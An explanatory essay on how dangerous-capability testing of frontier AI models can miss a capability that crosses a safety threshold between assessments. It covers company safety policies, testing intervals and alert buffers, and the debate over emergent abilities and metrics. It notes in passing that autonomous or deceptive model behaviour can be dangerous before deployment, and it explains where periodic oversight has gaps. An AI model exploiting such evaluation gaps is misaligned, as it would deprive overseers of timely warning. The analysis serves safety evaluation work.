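# Can dangerous AI capabilities jump between safety assessments?

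## What would it mean for a dangerous capability to jump between assessments?

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model has abilities that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. Developers of the most advanced models do this under written safety policies, which state what they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

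Developers run these tests at intervals. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls an independent evaluation a snapshot of a system, and development continues afterwards. If the system's ability at hazardous tasks grows slowly from one test to the next, the developer can see it approaching a dangerous level and prepare, but if it jumps past that level between tests, the developer finds out only afterwards.

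### What developers test for

Three fields recur across the policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons (sometimes with nuclear and radiological ones), and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research harms nobody directly, but it is included because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on the other dangers faster than existing oversight can handle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this concern explicitly.

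CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, so skill alone is not enough. In one biology study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage lab work. Cyber operations don't require that physical work. A model can act directly on code, terminals and networks, which is one reason CSIS gives for faster progress towards real harm there.

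A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels in each field, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. For AI research, one of the tests in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

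Nobody can measure such a level directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the leading developers' industry body, describes three kinds of evidence. The quickest is a comparison of the new model with an older, already assessed one on automated benchmarks, which takes days. A more thorough assessment checks whether the model removes a specific bottleneck, for instance by troubleshooting virology experiments as well as a specialist, and can take a couple of weeks. The most realistic approach simulates a large part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it. Simulations cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically, not for every model. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that researchers needed almost a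 year after the release of GPT-4 to design and carry out trials of its usefulness for planning biological attacks.

The most informative tests therefore cost too much to run continuously, so developers need to allow for what happens between them. When Google DeepMind launched its policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a capability threshold. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "alert thresholds" below the capability thresholds to flag when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. The buffer is the distance between an alert threshold and the capability threshold above it.

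### Four meanings of "sudden"

People who argue about whether AI abilities appear suddenly often mean different things by "suddenly". CSET separates suddenness from unpredictability in its account of "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and unexpectedly present in larger ones. Testers need to distinguish four meanings.

In the strict mathematical sense, a sudden change is a discontinuity, a break in the curve where the value changes by a fixed amount however small a step one takes along the horizontal axis. Such breaks are common when the horizontal axis is time. For example, researchers found that asking a language model to "think step by step" could make it much better at mathematics with no further training. A plot of what users could get out of an existing model over time would be flat, then jump when the trick became known. The ability of the best publicly available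 model also changes in jumps, since it changes only on release days, but these jumps need not surprise anyone if they are well advertised.

A steep rise in capability can still be continuous. Suppose a model's success rate on a task climbs from 10% to 90% as training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, grows fourfold. A developer could in principle train models at any point in between and watch them score 30%, 50% and 70%, but one who trains only at the two ends would see only the 10% and the 90%. Three-digit addition is the standard real example. As models grew, their rate of fully correct answers rose sharply at a certain scale, while CSET reports that their accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly.

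A capability gain can be above trend even when progress is smooth, because the trend is set by past progress. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives a worked example of what it calls double the rate of progress. If a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined effective gain is ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would be a gain of 81 times. Spread evenly, that is growth of about 44% a month, compared with about 20% in a normal year, so the doubled year need not include a sudden jump in any single month. Whether a gain counts as above trend also depends on the baseline. Anthropic uses both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI in the research.

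A jump can also mean a gain that nobody forecast, which depends on the forecasters as much as on the model. The Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt has run forecasting competitions with real money on AI benchmarks. According to CSET, the forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of what models achieved on certain tasks by 2022, while those made in 2022 for 2023 came much closer. Forecasters may simply have learned how fast models were improving, even if growth became no smoother.

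A capability can improve quickly and still be predictable. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. That is fast growth, but anyone who extended the curve could have expected a new model that lands on it. Slow, regular improvement can also take everyone by surprise if nobody measured the skill.

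### Sudden along which axis?

A jump also has to be defined relative to a horizontal axis. The finest-grained axis is the sequence of steps within a single training run. Developers can track some quantities during a run, such as perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and the Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to monitor such indicators on live dashboards. But extrapolating from a half-trained model to the finished one remains difficult, so a skill that appears abruptly midway through a run may be discovered only after the run ends.

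Most of the older literature plots performance against model size or training compute. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) recounts that in BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks assembled by 450 researchers, performance on most tasks rose smoothly as models grew, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped. Raw compute is a poor measure for comparing models from different years, because a newer model may get far more out of the same amount of calculation. Effective compute corrects for this. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute has grown by a factor of K when a model's improvement on the relevant tasks equals what the developer would have got by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. For example, doubling the calculation and using an algorithm that gets twice as much from each operation counts as a fourfold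 increase.

The correction is only partial. Anthropic described the measure as an open research question and applied it to pretrained models, which have finished the long first phase of learning from text. It had no comparable metric for later gains from fine-tuning, better prompts or software tools built around a model, so it tracked those by calendar time.

Developers and regulators mostly see successive models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The category changed from one model to the next, but the labels alone do not show how much capability increased, because models just below and just above a boundary can be nearly equal in skill.

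Safeguards take time to build, and a capability that rises gradually with compute can still rise abruptly over time or from one model to the next. Suppose an ability improves steadily over a hundredfold increase in compute. If a developer covers that range in ten small steps over five years, the ability rises gradually by every measure. If the developer covers it in one model generation and six months, the ability improves just as steadily with compute, but it leaps between two models and leaves very little time to react. Training methods also matter. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it develop and release better models more often, with less training than before.

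### The missed crossing

For a testing schedule, the jump that matters is a missed crossing. Let C be a model's dangerous capability, T the capability threshold and B the buffer, all on the same scale. A missed crossing occurs when C is below T − B at one assessment, so no alert goes off, and rises above T before the next. C must therefore have grown by more than B within a single assessment interval, though that growth can be smooth or abrupt.

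Take an invented scale on which the threshold is 100 and the buffer 20, so that the alert level is 80.

| Capability at the assessment | What happens before the next one | Alert at the assessment? | Missed crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Steady growth to 90 | No | No |
| 75 | Steady growth to 105 | No | Yes |
| 10 | Overnight leap to 60 | No | No |
| 85 | Overnight leap to 140 | Yes | No |
| 40 | Overnight leap to 110 | No | Yes |

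The steady climb from 75 to 105 is a missed crossing even though it isn't a jump, while the leap from 10 to 60 is not a missed crossing. Before the leap from 85 to 140, the test gave the alert it was meant to give, but the leap may still be a disaster if the developer has done nothing about the alert.

Steady exponential growth can easily carry a capability past both the alert level and the threshold between two assessments. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the threshold is 16 hours, the alert level is 4 hours (a buffer of two doublings), and a model scores 3 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will pass 16 hours in a little under ten months and reach 24 hours by the next assessment a year later, with no change in the growth rate. An assessment at six months would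 have found a horizon of about eight and a half hours and raised the alert in time.

C has to mean what a capable user could draw out of the model at a given moment, which can rise after testing even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore included headroom for the chance that someone would fine-tune or steal a model in the months after a test and bring it up to a threshold. Testers also observe only scores, never C itself. If they fail to draw out an ability the model already has, the result can look just like a missed crossing, but running equally weak tests more often would not help because the problem is in the measurement.

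The harm from a late discovery depends on the capability. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide deployment, so if a model crosses a danger threshold during training, the developer can still catch it before release. Autonomous or deceptive behaviour, or an ability that a sophisticated thief would want, can be dangerous while the model is still in the laboratory. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference by calling for safeguards against misuse before deployment when a model reaches its High capability level, and for safeguards during development as well when a model reaches Critical.

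Whether people trust periodic testing depends largely on how they expect capabilities to grow. Someone who expects smooth growth can use past gains to estimate the next one, choose a somewhat larger buffer, and trust the tests. For someone who expects abrupt growth, past gains put no limit on the next one, so a model that looks harmless at one assessment could be well past the threshold by the next, whatever the buffer. The Forum observes that developers who raise capability in small, planned increments typically meet fewer surprises. It also observes that many developers set fixed triggers for a full assessment even when a model seems far from any threshold, in case the benchmarks have missed a jump. But smooth growth doesn't guarantee that periodic testing will work, since annual testing missed the model with the 3-hour horizon even though it improved steadily.

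## What do fixed testing intervals assume about growth?

A developer that tests at fixed intervals decides in advance how far a model may develop before its next full assessment. The buffer then has to be at least as large as any gain the model could make between assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules with numerical testing intervals.

### The rules and the reasons for them

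Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, a quick preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions triggered a new comprehensive assessment. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. The second was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, which draw more out of an existing model, for example through better prompts. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

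The comprehensive assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that moderately resourced outsiders could use. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. The policy does not explain why the multiple was four.

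OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a smaller multiple. OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after every major algorithmic breakthrough. It also planned to forecast risks, because safeguards such as hardened security take time to build and it wanted early notice. In one of the document's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and update their scaling estimates. They project that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months, so they start preparing before training ends.

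Google DeepMind's 2024 framework made the buffer one testing interval long. It aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute, which it equated with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alert was to come from tests that the company was confident a model would pass before it came within one interval of a capability threshold. The review *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that DeepMind aimed for this schedule but did not commit to it.

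None of these rules still applies. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced both of its figures with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The company had planned to put the first version of its framework into practice by early 2025, so it dropped the figures at about the time they were due to take effect. Under the April 2026 version, the latest listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses later versions of the model if they have gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

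OpenAI dropped its twofold rule from its April 2025 framework, which ties testing to deployments, such as the release of a new frontier model or an update with an unexpectedly large gain. The change log lists twelve key changes but not the rule's removal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses alongside the older document, also places tests before deployment. Anthropic kept its rule until it rewrote its policy in 2026.

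The old multiples are still worth studying because they quantify how much growth a developer was willing to allow between tests.

### How much growth fits inside a buffer

Take a capability that grows exponentially at a steady rate. For growth of this kind it is easiest to measure the buffer as a ratio, so let b be the logarithm of the threshold divided by the alert level. Let g be the rate at which the logarithm of the capability rises, and Δ the interval between assessments. The worst case is a model that scores just under the alert level. By the next assessment the logarithm of its capability will have risen by g × Δ, so the developer avoids a missed crossing only if

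g × Δ ≤ b.

With logarithms to base 2, this means that the interval must not contain more doublings than the buffer does.

How much the time horizon grows between assessments depends heavily on its doubling time. The middle column shows this growth over a six-month interval for three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
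| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 3.8 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |

Suppose a developer sets the alert level at half the threshold, a buffer of one doubling, and tests every six months. The schedule works if capabilities double every eight months, but the buffer is too small if they double much faster. A model just under the alert level would end the interval about 20% above the threshold with a doubling time of 4.7 months, and about 40% above it with a doubling time of four months.

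The buffer also has to cover any time the developer needs to respond before the model reaches the threshold. If testing and building safeguards take a further period L, the condition becomes g × (Δ + L) ≤ b. With six months between tests and three months to respond, the buffer has to cover nine months of growth, as in the right-hand column. At a four-month doubling time, the alert level would have to be about a fifth of the threshold.

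An interval set in effective compute has the advantage over a calendar interval of shortening when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's normal year of ninefold growth, a twofold rise takes about 3.8 months, a fourfold rise 7.6 months and a sixfold rise 9.8 months. If progress doubles in speed, each takes half as long. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the six-month limit would have triggered a test first in the normal year, while in the faster year the compute condition would have triggered one after less than four months. The extra tests would not make safeguards quicker to build, though, and a buffer of fixed size in compute gives half as much time to respond when progress is twice as fast.

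### Smooth curves that are too steep

Choosing a compute interval also requires an assumption about how quickly hazardous skills improve as effective compute grows. Suppose a model's success rate on a hazardous task follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on this curve their natural logarithm (the log-odds) rises by a constant amount, s, for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A larger s means a steeper curve.

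A model that succeeds 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of about −2.94. A fourfold rise in compute is 0.6 of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale. If s is 2, the log-odds rise by 1.2 to −1.74, a success rate of about 15%. If s is 6, they rise by 3.6 to 0.67, a success rate of about 66%. The same calculation for all three developers' multiples gives the following results.

| Rise in effective compute | Success rate if s = 2 | Success rate if s = 6 |
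|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 9% | 24% |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2025) | 15% | 66% |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 20% | 85% |

Both curves are smooth. Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% success rate. On the flatter curve, a developer who tests at every fourfold rise sees 5%, 15%, 37% and then 66%, so two results show clear progress before the model crosses the threshold. On the steeper curve, the model passes 50% after roughly a threefold rise, and the developer's next result after 5% is 66%. The first result is 5% on both curves, so the developer can't tell from it which curve the model is on.

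The condition for steady growth also applies here, with log-odds in place of the logarithm of capability. If the alert level is 5% and the threshold is 50%, a twofold interval is safe only when s is below about 9.8, a fourfold interval only when s is below about 4.9, and a sixfold interval only when s is below about 3.8. A developer can therefore rely on its schedule only if it knows that no hazardous skill rises more steeply than the limit for the interval it chose.

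One way around this is to lower the alert level. With s at 6 and a fourfold interval, the alert would have to go off at a success rate of about 2.6%. That is hard to measure, because a model with that success rate would fail all of 50 independent attempts in about one test out of four. With s at 10, the alert level would have to be about 0.2%.

Another remedy is to shorten the interval near the threshold. Anthropic allowed for this in 2025. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This would work well on the flatter curve, where 37% is visibly close to 50%, but nobody would have a reason to slow down at 5% on the steeper curve.

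Setting test intervals by effective compute eases the problem a little, because a better algorithm that raises scores also brings the next test forward. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. One hazardous skill can improve much faster than that average, and whether the developer gets a warning depends on how fast that skill improves.

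Separate conditions for compute and fine-tuning leave another gap, because gains from the two can add up. Under Anthropic's rule, a model could gain slightly less than fourfold effective compute and slightly less than six months of better elicitation without triggering a comprehensive assessment. If the elicitation were worth as much as the compute, a model on the flatter curve would go from 5% to nearly 37%, rather than 15%, before Anthropic had to test it fully. Google DeepMind's 2024 buffer had the same weakness, because it covered a sixfold rise in compute or three months of fine-tuning, but not necessarily both.

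### Did developers have evidence for a limit?

None of the three policies reports a measured upper limit on how steeply capabilities can grow. Anthropic's comprehensive assessment included informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. The company said it would try to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgments about risk. It also wrote that it was very difficult to estimate what capabilities others might draw out of a model in the months after testing, given the state of research.

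Google DeepMind needed the strongest evidence because its 2024 plan depended on being confident that a model would pass the early tests a full sixfold increase in effective compute before it reached the threshold. To justify that confidence, it needed curves showing how dangerous capabilities had changed with effective compute over several generations of models. It published no such curves in the framework, which it described as exploratory and based on preliminary research. OpenAI promised sustained research into scaling trends for dangerous capabilities, which would provide the right kind of evidence, but in 2023 that research was still only planned.

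Later experience across the industry did not establish a limit on what the next model can do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers cannot yet reliably predict how improvements on particular benchmarks will translate into real-world capabilities. It does consider large departures from the historical pattern between model generations informative, which is a reason to examine an unusual model more closely but does not limit what the next one can do. Even a careful record of past progress would cover only the skills that testers had measured and the training methods that developers had used.

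Without a known limit, a developer can still adjust its testing schedule as it learns. Google DeepMind has said since 2025 that it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the buffer no longer seems adequate for the rate of progress. This should work when growth speeds up gradually. If a doubling time falls from eight months to under five, a few rounds of testing will reveal the change, and the developer can shorten the interval. The adjustment comes too late if a skill goes from 5% to 66% within one interval, because the test that reveals the rapid growth also shows that the skill has already passed the threshold.

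Developers can also allow for error in the test result. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and that a developer can turn it into an upper bound by adding a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would find. It faults OpenAI's 2025 framework for omitting such a buffer and for hardly mentioning forecasts, which the 2023 version had treated as central. The later governance framework does refer to "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI reports, for example, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence of a crossing. This precaution helps when a result is ambiguous. But even if the 5% result on the steeper curve is accurate, the developer still needs to know how much the skill can grow before the next test.

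## How much of the reported sudden emergence came from the choice of metric?

Most of the evidence on whether a skill can rise as steeply as the curve with s = 6 comes from a dispute over the "emergent abilities" that researchers reported in language models in 2022. A year later, critics argued that these abilities seemed sudden mainly because of how researchers scored the answers.

### The 2022 catalogue

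*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most later work uses this definition. On a plot against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the climb.

The catalogue drew mostly on results from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a series of models from Anthropic. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Usually the prompt included a few worked examples and the model had no extra training for the task. The catalogue also covered techniques that helped only large models, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model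 to write out its intermediate steps.

| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

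The Word in Context test shows why the catalogue worried people. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later passed without the architectural changes they had suggested. The version that passed used roughly nine times as much compute as PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, which used about as much as GPT-3.

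Wei and colleagues gave two caveats that participants in the later dispute often left out. The first was that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because of better training data. The second was that a metric that gives no partial credit could hide gradual progress. To check this, they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer, on six emergent BIG-bench tasks. Loss fell even among small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. They still considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also could not tell from the loss curves at what scale accuracy would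 rise sharply.

### From a smooth skill to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, expressed the warning about metrics as a mathematical model. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or digits. As models grow, their average loss per token falls smoothly, roughly as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−loss), so p rises smoothly towards 1.

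Suppose a task's answer has L tokens and the researcher gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. The table shows this chance for a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Fully correct answers (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
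| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80% has learned a great deal, but its exact-match score on a ten-token answer is still only 11%. The much smaller step from 90% to 99% raises that score from 35% to 90%. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would have seen progress all along. In general, for an answer of L tokens, a small percentage gain in per-token accuracy produces about L times that percentage gain in the exact-match score, so longer answers make steeper curves. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 55% multiplies the score on a ten-token answer by 2.6.

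Multiple-choice accuracy can also make gradual improvement look sudden. A model scores zero on a question until it gives the correct option more probability than any other, and then it scores one. Its probability for the correct option can therefore rise for a long time before the score changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent. They used the formula as an approximation and tested it in three ways.

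They first tested four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and found steady improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

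Most of the other model families were closed to outside researchers, so for BIG-bench the team analysed published results. Using Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, they found that reported jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the team rescored its tasks that had shown a jump in multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcome.

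In the last test, the team deliberately created emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. One family of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct pictures, and its average error fell smoothly with size. When the team defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

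These tests show that the choice of metric can produce an apparent jump. The 92% figure, however, is the share of reported jumps that appeared under two suspect metrics, not the share that vanished on rescoring. The team rescored only two arithmetic tasks and a handful of LaMDA tasks. If most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Nobody has measured what fraction of all the reported jumps the metric explains. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applied to the ones already claimed.

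### Replies to the mirage argument

Jason Wei responded to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that exact match is often the measure people care about, so a jump in it matters even if some other score is smooth. If a model is asked for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be a poor measure of whether the model can add. Safety testers have a similar reason to look at complete successes, since an attack with one failed step may achieve nothing.

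Edit distance can treat a badly wrong answer in arithmetic as a near miss. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but only one digit is wrong. They also object to the plots that use more test questions and show accuracy rising smoothly, because the vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

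*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) raises a more technical objection to the Brier score. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, yet moving from the first to the second looks like a large and smooth improvement. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge. Du, Zeng and colleagues calculate that only the largest model beat this guessing baseline on the four BIG-bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted, though the result depends on their assumption about how the original team had normalised the scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise draws attention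 to how a metric compares with a baseline suited to the task, as well as whether it is continuous.

A model's probability for the correct answer can mislead in the same way. Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, and diverged only at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. A smooth curve for the right answer alone can therefore reflect a general change in how the model spreads its probability, even if the model is not getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

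Some jumps also remained under other metrics. One BIG-bench task asks models to transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and Jason Wei points out that even the cross-entropy loss on this task bends sharply away from its earlier trend. On this and two other tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues saw a sudden rise under every metric BIG-bench provided, including those that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that one partial-credit metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, itself changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly, which weakens the partial-credit evidence but not the evidence from the loss.

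Du and colleagues produced the most systematic evidence for real turning points. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve datasets. Instead of plotting the scores against model size, they plotted them against pre-training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting its training text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size.

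On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in English and in Chinese), all three models stayed at guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The researchers also plotted the Brier score and the probability of the correct option for MMLU and the Chinese exam. The turning point remained when they counted a Brier score of 0.75 as guessing.

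The curves bend at a loss of 2.2 and then climb gradually, so a developer who tested often enough would see the climb begin. But the developer couldn't predict from earlier scores where the bend would come. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard datasets, so those results alone gave no reason to expect improvement at 2.2 or any other value. The 2.2 figure also doesn't transfer to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a later experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

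### Too few models and too few questions

A curve can also look abrupt because researchers measured it at too few points. The model families in the 2022 catalogue had few large members, with wide gaps in training compute between them. The largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much training compute as the next largest. The ratio was about 43 for Gopher and about 66 for Chinchilla. On the flatter curve from the testing calculations (s = 2), a skill would rise from 5% to about 58% across the Gopher gap, which would look like a sudden jump on a plot with four models.

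The Gopher gap is far wider than any of the developers' testing intervals, so a jump across it doesn't show whether the skill could go from harmless to dangerous within one interval. Jason Wei concedes that accuracy might look smooth if researchers had models of every size. But he argues that the flat stretch before the rise would still give no warning of it, and that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

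Small test sets are a separate problem because they can hide improvement. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Success rates could rise tenfold with each generation of models, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and every generation could still score zero.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, addressed this problem with a method called PassUntil, which has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice. The estimated success rate is successes divided by attempts, so a second success on attempt 40,000 would give an estimate of 1 in 20,000. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question, they could detect success rates near 1 in 100,000, and they found steady improvement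 among small models that ordinary tests would have scored at zero.

If the loss on each token follows the usual scaling law, the success rate of a model with N parameters should be about exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are now positive constants fitted to the task. They then fitted this formula to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. The forecasts below come from their more detailed method, which fits each question separately and uses the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones.

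| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The emoji task is the most informative because researchers often cite it as an example of emergence. Hu and colleagues' forecast was about a fifth too high, but they predicted complete successes using models that would have looked incapable on an ordinary test. However, the extrapolation was short. The team scaled training data in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model used to make the forecast. That falls between OpenAI's old twofold interval between safety assessments and Anthropic's fourfold one.

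Their method did not work on every task. They also examined eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, which they called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. They could fit curves to the results on the five accelerating tasks afterwards but did not claim to predict those results.

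Hu and colleagues proved that improvement on a task with many steps decelerates in their mathematical model, although having many steps is a common explanation for emergence. If every step follows the scaling law at its own speed, the slowest step increasingly holds back the whole task. They suggested that an AI model may instead contain several mechanisms for solving a problem, with a faster-improving one taking over as the model grows. This idea fitted the curves well, although they described their test of it as superficial. If it is right, a forecast fitted to the early mechanism will be too low once another takes over.

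### Rescoring afterwards and forecasting beforehand

The rebuttal showed that a run of zeros followed by a high score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, since smooth progress, a strict metric and a small test can together produce the same pattern. But Schaeffer and colleagues rescored jumps that people had already seen. A safety tester has to use smooth measurements of today's model to predict when later models will often complete the whole task.

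A small error in predicting per-token accuracy can become a large error in predicting exact-match accuracy. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get each token right 90% of the time, give or take five percentage points. By the exact-match formula, the model's accuracy on ten-token answers could then be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the developer can't tell whether the model will cross it, even with a good forecast of the underlying skill. Jason Wei wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict the metric people care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. Hu and colleagues have since provided some evidence for small models over a short range.

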